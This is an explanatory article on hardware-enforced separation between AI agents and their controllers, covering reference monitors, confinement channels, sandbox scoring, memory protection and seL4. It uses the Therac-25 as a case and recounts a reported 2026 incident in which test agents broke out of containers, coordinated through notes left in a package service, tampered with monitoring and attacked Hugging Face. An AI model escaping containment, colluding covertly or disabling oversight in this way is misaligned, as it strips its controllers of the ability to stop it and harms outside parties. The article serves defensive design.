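# Hardware-enforced separation between AI systems and their controllers

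## What is separated from what, and why

Hardware-enforced separation uses circuits, wiring and physical distance to keep an AI system away from things its controllers reserve for themselves, such as the internet, access keys, activity records and the off switch. Much of the theory dates from the 1970s and early 1980s, when people with different rights had to share one computer and could not all be assumed honest. Now the untrusted party can also be a program that writes code, runs it, and tries something else when that fails.

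Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an agent as a model plus a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The AI system includes both, along with any other program the agent starts. Hardware separates this system from its controller, which consists of the people, programs and circuits that direct the system, watch it and can stop it.

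### An agent in a data centre

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to fix bugs in its software. The agent runs on a server in a data centre. A second program, the supervisor, runs outside the agent's reach and receives every request the agent makes to open a file or contact an address. The supervisor checks each request against a list of rules, then grants or refuses it. If a granted request needs an access key, the supervisor attaches the key itself, so the agent never holds one. It also writes each request to a log store. A single network link connects the supervisor to the outside world. An operator can trip a stop circuit by hand to cut the power to the agent's server.

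Engineers already build most of this separation. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and its supervisor in two virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical computer) with hardware protection between them. The agent's machine has only two ways out, one for network traffic and one for files, and both lead to the supervisor. Help Net Security's *Spectro Cloud previews PaletteAI Agent Launchpad for air-gapped AI deployments* (2026) describes a commercial product, in early preview, that also keeps the supervisor and credentials outside the agent's virtual machine. The vendor says a separate network processor can stop an agent even after it escapes, but the article gives no test results for this. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a stop circuit with electromechanical switches that disconnect a data centre's network cables,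 but this design exists only on paper.

### What the controllers keep for themselves

| Resource | What its loss would allow |
|---|---|
| Network | The AI system could send data out, fetch programs and reach other people's machines. |
| Credentials (passwords and access keys) | It could act in someone else's name, wherever that person has rights. |
| Permissions | It could rewrite the supervisor's rules and grant itself whatever else it lacks. |
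| Logs | It could erase or falsify the record, and investigators could no longer reconstruct what happened. |
| Stop circuit | It could keep running after its operators ordered it to stop. |
| Training signal (the scores from which a model learns) | It could raise its own scores and so shape how later versions behave. |
| Weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A copy could run on a machine that has none of these barriers. |

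At least two of these losses have been documented. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI bypassed their network isolation and reached the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits after recent incidents found that some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs.

The stop circuit matters because there is no quick substitute for it from outside. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system quickly. Even if they could, cutting grid power might not stop the system, because data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events kept running on backup power.

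In the *Airlock* design, an agent that takes over its entire virtual machine, including the operating system, still faces the same rules, lacks the credentials and cannot alter the logs. All three protections depend on the supervisor's machine, so they fail together if it is compromised. Two measures limit what the agent gains from a breach, though neither prevents one. Abdollahi and colleagues anchor log entries in an outside ledger, so that an investigator can detect later changes to anything written before the supervisor was taken over. The agent also does not hold the user's keys, so it lacks them even if it finds a network route that bypasses the supervisor.

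### Channels, barriers and the trusted computing base

A channel is any path by which information or commands pass between an AI system and something else. The network link is one example, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) lists files, shared memory and messages to other processes in its assumptions about isolation. A barrier is a fixed, non-learned mechanism that closes or limits a channel, or denies a resource altogether. Running a program that enforces a list of rules can create a barrier, as can leaving out a cable.

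Every barrier depends on a trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold. A part is called "trusted" because the protection depends on it, whether or not it deserves trust. In the data-centre example, the trusted computing base includes the supervisor, the operating system beneath it, the processor, the processor's built-in software and the stop circuit. The agent is outside it, because the protection is meant to hold however the agent misbehaves.

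Designs differ considerably in which components must be trusted. Abdollahi and colleagues trust the hardware, its firmware and the supervisor's virtual machine, but not the host computer's operating system, which they assume may be hostile and may even collude with the agent. In *Kairos* (2026), a design that holds back an agent's actions until a monitor releases them, the host is also trusted. Mickens and colleagues include a misbehaviour detector among the trusted components but don't specify how it works. A claim that a design "contains" an agent is hard to assess without knowing which components are trusted.

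A fail-safe state is the condition a system enters when something breaks and in which it can do no harm. In *Guillotine*, the program that supervises the model restarts into offline isolation if one of its internal checks fails or the processor reports an unexpected error. A stop circuit can also be wired to fail safe. If its relay needs current to stay closed, a broken control wire opens the relay and cuts power to the server. If the relay needs current to open, the same break leaves the agent running and disables the operator's stop button.

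### Three ideas from 1972 to 1981

The standard for the supervisor comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to use one computer at the same time. The study describes a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what is allowed. Programs must not be able to tamper with the monitor or bypass it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

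Anderson applied the requirements to a real machine, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. This check fell short of a reference monitor because it did not cover every access. Most of the operating system ran with it suspended, even when working on a user's behalf. The operating system as a whole did not qualify either. With its supporting software it was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and a series of successful break-ins had shown that it could be tampered with. The same three requirements can be applied to the data-centre example, and *Kairos* adopts them for AI agents almost unchanged.

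A year later, in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer who gives private data to somebody else's program can be sure that the program passes nothing back to its owner. He sorted the leaks into three groups. Storage channels are places, such as files, that the confined program can write to and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels are outputs the program has to produce, such as the bill for its services, in which it can encode a little extra information. Covert channels carry information although nobody built them for communication. For instance, a program can vary its load on the machine, and another program on the same machine can detect the change in speed.

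Total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program, is one sufficient remedy. Lampson dismissed it as impractical because even routine operating system services can carry a signal. His workable version lets a confined program call only programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts, and the operating system has to be among the trusted ones. The operating system must then make the program's effect on each covert channel follow a pattern the customer has set, slowing the program down if necessary. Where this is too burdensome, the customer can settle for a limit on how many bits leak. Lampson estimated that a restricted form of bill still leaks a few bits or a few tens of bits. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a survey of agent security, treats sandboxing AI agents as the same problem.

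Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed giving each component its own separate computer and running wires only between components that have to communicate. This removes most security problems, and only the few computers that do security-critical jobs still need to be checked. When separate computers cost too much, a small program called a separation kernel can imitate this arrangement on one machine. The kernel succeeds if, for every component, the shared machine is indistinguishable from a separate one.

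That aim gives a way to check for unwanted channels. One cuts the permitted channels on paper by replacing each shared object with two private copies. If the components are then completely isolated from one another, the permitted channels were the only ones. Rushby's example of such a kernel took up about 5,000 words of memory, small enough to make Anderson's third requirement realistic. It was this small partly because its builders banned direct memory access, which lets devices reach memory without going through the processor's protection.

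### Faults, errors and search

A barrier can fail for three reasons. Parts can wear out or malfunction at random, as when the stop relay sticks or a stray particle flips a bit in the supervisor's memory. Designers can make mistakes, so that the barrier works as designed but still leaves a gap. Finally, the AI system can look for a way through.

Engineers can handle random faults well because they can measure how often a relay sticks and add a second relay. A design error has no such failure rate. It is present in every copy from the first day and has no effect until the right circumstances trigger it. An agent that searches for those circumstances can reach them much sooner than ordinary use would. Suppose one request in a billion triggers a flaw in the supervisor. At a thousand ordinary requests a day, that would happen about once in 2,700 years. An agent sending ten thousand varied requests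 a second would trigger the flaw in a little over a day by blind guessing, and sooner if it learned from the refusals.

Anderson saw this difference in the commercial systems of 1972. Their designers had assumed a benign environment, so the controls contained accidents but failed against deliberate attacks. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, the Cambridge computer scientists Ross Anderson and Roger Needham later made the same point about security protocols. These are exchanges of only two to five messages, yet experts were still finding mistakes in them years after publication. Anderson and Needham attributed the difficulty to an opponent who can alter messages at will, which they said amounts to programming a machine whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

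All of this applies even if the AI system is not hostile. Mickens and colleagues want to stop escapes "by accident or intentional malice", and an agent that is only trying to complete its task may try a second route when the first is blocked. It may also escape by simple means. Abdollahi and colleagues cite cases in which agents got out of containers and virtual machines through existing misconfigurations and programming bugs.

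Testing gives only limited assurance that a system is secure. The Air Force study reported that every known attempt by "tiger teams", groups hired to break into systems, had so far succeeded. If an attempt did fail, Anderson wrote, nobody could conclude that the system was secure, only that its state was unknown. The study therefore required a checker small enough to analyse completely.

### An early catalogue for AI

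The first attempts to apply this to AI came before the agents that now need it. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy considered a future machine with human-level abilities or better, and reported no experiments. They listed five types of isolation: physical disconnection from networks, programming languages that rule out unsafe operations, operating-system limits on a process, virtual machines, and emulation of a processor one instruction at a time. They advised combining different types, since methods of the same type tend to share weaknesses.

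The guidelines also sort containment by how much it burdens researchers. Light containment, such as virtual machines and firewalls, is convenient enough for everyday use. Medium containment, which includes specialised hardware, adds a modest burden. Heavy containment aims to hold a superintelligence and might allow it only a few yes-or-no answers. Much of the containment used for agents in 2026 is light by this scale. The guidelines had already warned that every major virtualisation and sandboxing product examined for them had shown critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years.

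Babcock and colleagues pointed out that taking a laboratory machine off the internet does nothing to protect the tests running on it, the programs monitoring it or the hardware itself, and this is still true. Like Lampson's customer, the controller of an AI system has to worry about data getting out, but also about the system gaining access to the log store or its own test scores.

### Why the barrier should not learn

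Developers can also constrain an AI system by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by using a second model to monitor the first. Abdollahi and colleagues accept that these measures reduce the risk, but note that they offer no deterministic guarantee. Developers estimate how a trained model will behave on new inputs from how it behaved on old ones, and an AI system that searches will produce inputs nobody has tried.

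Training can also make a monitor less reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns of this risk when developers use the monitor's output as a training signal. If a model scores better whenever the monitor flags nothing, training favours both good behaviour and bad behaviour that the monitor misses.

A fixed barrier avoids both difficulties because its behaviour depends on how it was built. A server without a network cable, for example, sends no packets whatever its model has learned. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* likewise bases its isolation assumption on how the system is organised, not on whether the agent cooperates.

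The drawback of a fixed barrier is that it can restrict an agent to a list of approved addresses but cannot distinguish a bug report from a stolen file sent to one of them. Abdollahi and colleagues say that their guarantee does not establish the intent behind actions the rules permit. A person or another system has to judge that intent, and in practice it is often another model. I think this is less a defect in the barriers than a limit on what they can do alone.

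*Kairos* separates the two jobs. Its guarantees cover what the fixed part does: every effect that leaves the agent's environment passes through the monitor, nothing becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and nobody outside sees an effect the monitor has refused. According to *Kairos*, these guarantees hold whatever the agent does and however the monitor decides. They do depend on assumptions, including the large one that the connection to the company supplying the model can be treated as internal and that the company is honest. Under those assumptions, a bad verdict can release a harmful action that the agent has submitted, but it cannot let the agent bypass the monitor.

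## How software permissions differ from hardware barriers

A software permission is a rule, stored as data or code, that a running program enforces. A hardware barrier is a limit set by circuits, wiring or a missing component, and programs on the AI system's side cannot change it. For example, a supervisor's list of rules and a missing network cable can both keep an agent off the internet, but the list is a software permission and the missing cable is a hardware barrier.

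Software permissions tend to be easier to change or bypass than hardware barriers. Their rules sit in files or memory, so anyone with enough rights on the machine can rewrite them, and one mistake in the enforcing program or the operating system beneath it may let a forbidden action through. However, software can distinguish between an agent's actions much more finely, because a program can read a request before allowing or refusing it.

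### "No internet access" enforced five ways

Suppose the company in the data-centre example wants the agent's server to have no internet access. The easiest method is to tell the model not to use the internet. The rule is a line of text in the model's input, next to the user's request and any files and web pages the agent has read. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, examined four open-source agents that people run on their own computers. Security guidance for these agents is stored in text files, only the model applies it, and later text can override it. *Ring-0 by Default* checks such rules against Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor and finds that they meet none.

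Developers can put the check in the agent's own software instead, but it has to cover every way the agent could perform the restricted action. In experiments on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), *Ring-0 by Default* found that when the file-editing tool's check blocked a write, the agent could still write the file through the command line, because the check applied only to that tool, not the whole process. A browsing tool with a list of blocked sites would have the same gap if the agent could also run network commands.

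A firewall is a program that blocks network traffic to any destination not on a permitted list. If it runs on the agent's own server, an agent with administrator rights can delete the rule. If it runs on a separate gateway, the agent has to break into the gateway, exploit a mistake in the list, or find a permitted destination that will forward its traffic.

The operating system can also take away a process's ability to open network connections. Linux can do this with filters that a process cannot remove once they are in place and that any process it starts inherits. To send data out, the agent then needs either a flaw in the kernel (the core of the operating system) or another process that will send the data for it. Kernel flaws are a real possibility because the Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of source code, far more than the operating system that Anderson thought too large.

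A hardware memory rule works at a lower level than a software permission. Programs operate a network card by reading and writing particular memory addresses. A circuit in the processor looks up each address in a table and blocks the access if the table has no entry for it. If the table for the agent's virtual machine leaves out the card's addresses, nothing the agent runs can operate the card directly. But the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, writes this table in memory, so a flaw in the hypervisor can undo the rule.

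If a server has no network cable, rewriting a software permission can't give it a wired connection. Someone has to enter the room and plug a cable in. To stay isolated, the server must also have no wireless card and no link to another machine that is online, and people can overlook either one.

| Method | Where the rule sits | Who can change it | What must fail | How finely it discriminates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
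| Instruction to the model | Text in the model's input | Anyone whose text reaches the model | The model's compliance | Any distinction that words can express |
| Firewall rule | A list on the server or a gateway | Administrators of that machine | The firewall, its settings or a permitted destination | By address, service and sometimes content |
| Operating-system restriction | The kernel's memory | Whoever launches the process, before it starts | The kernel, or a process outside the restriction | By type of operation |
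| Hardware memory rule | A table that the processor reads | The hypervisor | The hypervisor, the firmware or the processor | By device or block of memory |
| Missing cable | Nowhere | Anyone with a cable and access to the room | Physical security, or an overlooked second connection | On or off |

### Hardware that takes its settings from software

The memory rule falls between the two categories, since a program sets the rule and a circuit enforces it. Much hardware protection works this way. When a computer starts, its firmware (the software built into its components) typically decides which regions of memory to protect and which devices may access them. An attacker who controls the firmware can choose different settings, and the circuits will enforce those just as reliably.

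A mechanism that enforces memory permissions counts as a hardware barrier only if the agent cannot change its settings. If the agent's own operating system writes the memory table, an agent that takes over that operating system can grant itself access. The agent cannot do this if only a hypervisor it cannot reach writes the table.

Engineers can also make some settings permanent, or nearly so. A locked register is a small store on a chip that ignores changes to its value until the next restart. If the firmware sets and locks it before the agent runs, the agent cannot change the value even with full control of the operating system. However, an agent that had managed to alter the firmware could restart the machine and have a different value locked in. A fuse prevents this because it is a tiny element on the chip that the manufacturer or owner burns once, for example to disable a debugging port,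 and no later command can restore it. Leaving out a wire requires no lock or fuse, because there is no setting to change.

### A strength scale for sandboxes

A sandbox confines a program, but developers use the word for arrangements of very different strength. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* (March 2026) is an open attempt to score them. It divides a sandbox into seven layers: agent-host separation, computing resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over destructive actions, and logging. Each layer is scored from 0 to 4 for strength and from 0 to 3 for granularity. Granularity runs from no control, through on/off control and lists of allowed or blocked items, to separate policies for each resource.

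Four of the five methods fit the strength scale easily:

| Strength | Meaning | Example for "no internet access" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No enforcement | An open connection |
| 1 | Cooperative: the process can ignore the rule | Instruction to the model |
| 2 | Software enforces the rule | Firewall rule |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the rule, and the process cannot undo it | Operating-system restriction |
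| 4 | Structural: the resource does not exist inside the sandbox | Missing cable |

The hardware memory rule is harder to place. It would probably score 4, since the network card does not exist inside the agent's virtual machine. But a virtual machine whose software gives it no network device would also score 4. The taxonomy's own example of a 4 is the separation between agent and host in E2B, a cloud service that runs agents in microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly. A microVM relies on help from the processor, but it is still a program and can contain flaws that let an agent out. The scale thus gives the same score to the absence of a cable and to a program that has to work correctly. Comparing two designs that score 4 therefore also requires checking what belongs to each one's trusted computing base.

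Scoring each layer separately keeps a strong layer from hiding a weak one. E2B gets 4 for separating the agent from the host but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can freely read the access keys. According to the taxonomy, the most common arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and exposed keys, gives a false sense of security.

The published examples also fit the idea that greater strength reduces precision. No layer with a strength of 4 has the top granularity score, while several layers with a strength of 2 or 3 do. This evidence is weak because the examples cover only a handful of products. In addition, nearly every entry in the taxonomy's data comes from reading documentation, with little hands-on testing, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* (2026).

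The taxonomy recommends combining products and taking the highest score at each layer. This can overstate the protection, because a new component may add protection in one place while giving the agent more software to attack elsewhere, particularly if the component has its own network access.

### Software in place of interlocks: the Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold two radiotherapy machines that shared some software but differed in their hardware protection. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes the history of both. The older machine, the Therac-20, was based on a design that hospitals had used without a computer, and its computer only made it more convenient to operate. It had independent circuits to monitor the scanning that spreads the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks to block unsafe combinations of settings.

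AECL designed the Therac-25 around its computer from the start. The company relied more on software for safety and decided not to duplicate all of the older machine's hardware protection. The remaining hardware protection included a system to remove power after a hardware malfunction. The computer monitored that system and, depending on the fault, prevented treatment from starting, paused it or suspended it.

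Eleven Therac-25s went into use, and between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses and some of them died. The Therac-20 contained the same software error that Leveson and Turner connect with the deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences and nobody was injured. Nobody noticed the error in the Therac-20 until after the Therac-25 accidents. The older machine's years of safe operation were therefore weak evidence that its software was safe, because the hardware had been limiting the effects of the error.

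On the older machine, this software error could hurt someone only if an interlock also failed, while on the newer one the error alone could be enough. The mistakes involved race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two tasks happens to run first, so a fault could stay hidden through long periods of normal use.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis confused random faults with design errors. It left out programming errors, assuming that testing had reduced them and noting that software does not wear out. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10<sup>-11</sup>, a number for which Leveson and Turner found no justification.

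AECL then tried to repair the machine one fault at a time. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it blamed a small switch, changed the switch and told users that safety had improved. In November, Canadian regulators asked for additional hardware interlocks as well as software changes. In early 1986, AECL told two American hospitals that an overdose was impossible. After the second accident in Tyler that April, staff there identified a software error. Another patient received an overdose in Yakima, Washington, the following January. AECL recalled the machines in 1987 for extensive changes, including hardware safeguards against software errors.

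Leveson and Turner object to blaming the accidents on software error alone, since management and regulation contributed too. They conclude from the failed repairs that in complex software "there will always be another bug". The Therac-20 is good evidence that a simple interlock can limit the harm from a bug that nobody has found. Such protection has to stay independent of the software. But in *The Therac-25* (2017), a review written three decades after the accidents, Leveson reported that software often controlled the hardware backups that survived.

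### A permitted service as the way out: OpenAI in July 2026

OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment through something they had permission to use. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies for customers to measure the models' full ability.

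The agents worked in containers, which are software partitions that isolate programs on a shared operating system. The containers had no direct internet connection. Since the agents needed to install software packages, OpenAI let them contact an internal package service that could reach the internet.

On July 9, two agents separately broke out of their containers and took full control of the virtual machines around them. One then tried to reach the internet, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It got out by exploiting a flaw in the package service, as other agents had begun to do the day before. Agents then used access keys they had found online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break into parts of the company's infrastructure between July 11 and 13.

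In the case OpenAI describes, a software permission on network access failed where it made an exception for the package service. The rule against direct connections appears to have worked. The exception depended on the package service behaving correctly, so the service was part of the trusted computing base even though OpenAI had installed it as a convenience. No hardware barrier failed, because the agents were physically connected to the service and the service to the internet. OpenAI concludes that banning direct internet access was insufficient while agents could reach and exploit shared services.

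OpenAI also intended to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly by leaving notes in the package service. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Posting on the main message board required only the ordinary permissions for installing packages, so the agents could communicate without breaking through a barrier. METR understands that the service's makers did not design it to keep users from communicating. In Lampson's terms, the service was a storage channel.

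METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based this finding on messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and they say the agents were often unreliable and the records missed a small part of the activity. They did not check OpenAI's report, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the network boundary. That account is fairly credible, given how badly it reflects on OpenAI's precautions.

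OpenAI's repairs resembled AECL's. In May, agents had reached the internet through the package service, using an earlier flaw. By early July, agents had gained administrator control of the service, and their activity made it crash. OpenAI took it offline on July 5 and had rebuilt it within a day, blocking the flaws it knew of and removing a shared access key. Tests resumed on July 7. Shortly after midnight on July 8, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

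Leveson and Turner's warning against blaming a single cause applies here too, because a better network boundary would have addressed only part of what went wrong. OpenAI's monitoring had detected suspicious activity on June 27, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. The company also found that training had sometimes rewarded the models for probing their surroundings.

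The remedies OpenAI has announced are mostly stricter software controls, and none is a physical disconnection. Risky code now has to run in virtual machines, with one layer of network restrictions at the sandbox and an independent layer across the cluster. Technical controls block high-risk agents from reaching the internet, directly or indirectly, although the agents may use a service that provides stored copies of web content for specific tasks. The company is isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach.

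### What software does better

OpenAI's package service shows why controllers accept software boundaries. OpenAI wanted agents to install packages and do nothing else online, and a cable cannot enforce that limit. A program can permit a download but refuse an upload, or let an agent comment on a bug report without letting it delete the project. It can also hold an unusual request until a person has looked at it. Hardware works with addresses, voltages and directions of travel. A data diode, for example, is a link that carries data in only one direction, regardless of content.

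Software is also quicker to repair. OpenAI rebuilt its package service in less than a day, though the repair did not hold, and reported the flaw to the service's developer on July 6. A design flaw in a processor is harder to remove. The manufacturer can sometimes work around it with new firmware, as has happened with some side channels, but this may slow the processor. Otherwise the flaw stays until the owner replaces the chip, as does a wrongly burned fuse.

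Nobody can correct a mistake in a rule built into hardware, which weakens the case for putting every rule there. A complicated rule is likely to contain mistakes, and an AI system that finds one could keep exploiting it. Hardware suits rules that are simple and unlikely to change, such as "this server never connects to the internet".

Hardware barriers also cost more than software permissions. An operator can apply a new firewall rule to thousands of servers in minutes. According to METR, OpenAI's experiments that July launched tens of thousands of agents. Giving each one its own computer, as Rushby proposed for the components of a secure system, would have been very expensive.

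Many agents don't yet use the software protection already available. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they tested enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text. Operating systems normally separate the two. They conclude that established techniques like this could mitigate many of the weaknesses they found, though some of what agents do remains insecure by design.

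### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

The chief executive of the software company Coder, writing in TechRadar, calls the escape a red herring. He argues that OpenAI's sandbox was poorly built and that the incident "would have unfolded very differently with a properly configured sandbox". He rated the sandbox's network boundary 2 on the taxonomy's strength scale and its handling of credentials 0 or 1, based on the limited information then public. OpenAI's later report supports some of this criticism. Many agents had shared one access key for the package service until early July, and the service kept its route to the internet even after agents had misused it.

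Others think that tests like this one need physical isolation. Olson, in *OpenAI’s breach of Hugging Face* (2026), points out that a sandbox "is also just software" and can contain bugs, which the models inside are getting better at finding. She thinks an air gap, meaning computers with no connection to the internet, would almost certainly have prevented the attack on another company. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* (2026), Rafe Pilling of the security firm Sophos calls a completely air-gapped environment the appropriate place for such a test. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggests a practical version in Gold's *What went wrong* (2026), in which engineers might have to fly to the data centre and plug into the network there. She also wants companies to be able to cut a model's network access by hand.

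Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can recognise a properly configured sandbox before an agent has tested it. Ji notes that neither OpenAI nor the developer of the package service knew about the flaw that let the agents out. A good configuration therefore has to contain an agent even when a service inside the sandbox has an unknown flaw. Engineers could in principle achieve this by loading the necessary packages in advance and using a firewall to deny the service any route out, so that an agent that took it over would still be offline. But this relies on the firewall and its settings being right, and OpenAI had believed its own repairs were sufficient to resume testing on July 7.

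An air gap removes that dependence but has other drawbacks. Olson expects it to be expensive and slow, because researchers cannot easily fetch what they need during a test, and it may also make it harder to see how a model would behave in real conditions. An agent whose job is to browse the web cannot work behind one. The argument for an air gap is strong for ExploitGym, because it tests the skills an agent would need to break through a software boundary. The agents were instructed to attack software with their safeguards off, and the packages they needed could probably have been supplied in advance.

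Disconnection would still have left OpenAI's own systems exposed. Agents sharing a package service on an isolated network could have used it to exchange messages, as they did in July, and could have attacked other machines on that network. On July 19, agents in OpenAI's research environment took administrator control of a cluster of the company's servers. An air gap around the whole environment would not have prevented this by itself.

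## Separate processors and memory

Taking a server off the internet does not separate the agent from other programs on the same machine. In the *Airlock* design, for example, the agent and its supervisor share one computer, so the supervisor's rules are stored in the same memory chips as the agent's files. The hardware has to check every access to those chips.

### Reading one address

A processor always runs at some privilege level, which determines the instructions it will carry out. Ordinary programs, including any the agent runs, run at the lowest level. The operating system's kernel runs above them, and a hypervisor runs above the kernel. Only code at the higher levels can change the settings that control memory access. When a program asks the kernel for a service, the processor raises the level and jumps to the kernel's code in a single step, so the program cannot run its own instructions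 at the higher level.

The address goes to the memory management unit (MMU), a circuit in the processor that converts the addresses programs use into positions in the memory chips. The MMU divides addresses into pages, commonly of 4,096 bytes, so address 20,500 is byte 20 of page 5. It looks up page 5 in a page table, where the entry gives the page's position and records whether the program may read it, write to it or run it as code. If the entry is missing or does not allow reading, the MMU blocks the access and the processor hands control to the kernel, which usually ends the program.

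The kernel writes this table, so an agent that takes over the kernel could change it. Virtual machines guard against this with a second table, which the hypervisor controls. The first table gives only a position within the virtual machine's own memory, and the MMU looks up that position in the second table to find the actual location in physical memory. The agent can write any number in the first table, but none will lead to the supervisor's memory if no entry in the second table points there.

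Two lookups for every access would be slow, so the MMU keeps recent results in a small store, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When a hypervisor withdraws a page from a virtual machine, it must also clear the old result from the TLB. Otherwise, the MMU may still let the virtual machine access the page.

### Devices that reach memory themselves

Network cards, disks and GPUs (the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic) can read and write memory without going through the processor's MMU. The builders of Rushby's example kernel banned this direct memory access, but a ban is impractical on an AI server because the GPU has to move large amounts of data quickly.

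Modern servers use an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) instead, which sits between the devices and memory. For each device, the hypervisor or the host's operating system writes a table of the addresses the device may access, and the IOMMU blocks requests for any other address.

This check matters most when a virtual machine controls a device directly. LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* describes GPU passthrough, which gives a virtual machine direct access to a physical GPU, bypassing the host's operating system so that the GPU runs at nearly full speed. The agent's virtual machine can then set which addresses the GPU copies. Without an IOMMU, those addresses could include the supervisor's memory.

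An IOMMU checks only the requests that pass through it, and on some computers two devices can exchange data directly without going through it. The IOMMU also doesn't control how programs share a GPU's onboard memory, where a model's weights usually sit while the model runs. If two customers share a GPU, they depend on the GPU's own circuits and driver to keep their data apart.

| Check | What it blocks | Who configures it |
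|---|---|---|
| Privilege level | Programs changing memory settings or operating devices | The processor's designers fix the levels; the kernel and hypervisor choose the entry points |
| MMU, first table | A program reaching the memory of the kernel or another program | The kernel |
| MMU, second table | A virtual machine reaching the memory of the hypervisor or another virtual machine | The hypervisor |
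| IOMMU | A device reaching memory outside its allotted area | The hypervisor or the host's operating system |

### Sharing a kernel

Containers all run on the host's kernel, so one serious flaw in it can expose everything on the machine. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running containers and virtual machines, explains that an attacker who can corrupt the kernel's memory makes every protection built on top of that kernel irrelevant. OpenShell, a sandbox for AI agents, has the same problem because its supervisor runs on the same kernel as the agent.

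Agents can already escape from some containers. SandboxEscapeBench tested nine models on 18 container escapes. The founder of Edera told LinuxInsider that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped about half the time, and that the leading models always escaped from some common misconfigurations. Edera sells hypervisor-based isolation, so she has a commercial interest in these findings. However, the tested models are weaker than the newest ones, so the results may understate the present risk.

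A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that takes over that kernel is still restricted by the hypervisor's table. According to the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI adopted microVMs to give each sandbox a separate kernel. Isolation then depends on the shared hypervisor, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents OpenAI had set to attack its defences found ways out of virtual machines. OpenAI says it has disclosed and fixed the vulnerabilities.

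### seL4, a kernel with a proof

A shared program is less likely to contain such a flaw if it is small enough for people to prove it correct. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, meaning it provides only a few basic services: managing memory, running programs in turn and passing messages between them. Everything else, including device drivers, runs as ordinary programs in their own areas of memory. *MicroTEE* (2019) puts the kernel at about 8,700 lines of C code, a tiny fraction of the size of Linux.

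A program needs a capability for each operation it requests from seL4. A capability is a token that identifies an object and lists the operations the holder may perform on it. The kernel stores these tokens, so programs can't forge them. In the data-centre example, the agent could hold a capability for sending messages to the supervisor but none for contacting the network card's driver.

In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that seL4's C code matches its specification, a mathematical description of what each kernel operation may do. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes it as the first such proof for a general-purpose kernel. In symbols, it shows that

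behaviours(code) ⊆ behaviours(specification),

so the code never does anything that the specification does not allow. A proof-checking program, Isabelle/HOL, verified the reasoning.

The proof rules out classes of mistakes that attackers exploit, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes data past the end of the space set aside for it. But the code could follow its specification perfectly and still do something its users do not want, if the specification allows it, so *MicroTEE* overstates the result when it calls the kernel "bug-free".

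Later proofs therefore addressed whether the specification provides security. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, lists proofs that seL4 enforces its access rules and prevents forbidden flows of information. *It's Time* (2016) reports that the correctness proof also extends to the binary, the instructions the processor runs. As a result, the compiler, which translates C into those instructions, is no longer part of the trusted computing base.

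The information-flow proof comes closest to Rushby's aim of making a shared machine indistinguishable from separate ones. According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015), it establishes a property known as nonleakage. Imagine two copies of a machine that differ only in agent A's private data. If A has no permitted path to agent B, either directly or through another program, then B must observe the same things on both copies however long they run. If s and t are the two starting states and ≈<sub>B</sub> means "looks the same to B", then for any number of steps n:

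s ≈<sub>B</sub> t ⟹ run(s, n) ≈<sub>B</sub> run(t, n).

The proof shows that any single step preserves the match. The result for longer runs follows by induction, so the proof does not have to consider every possible run.

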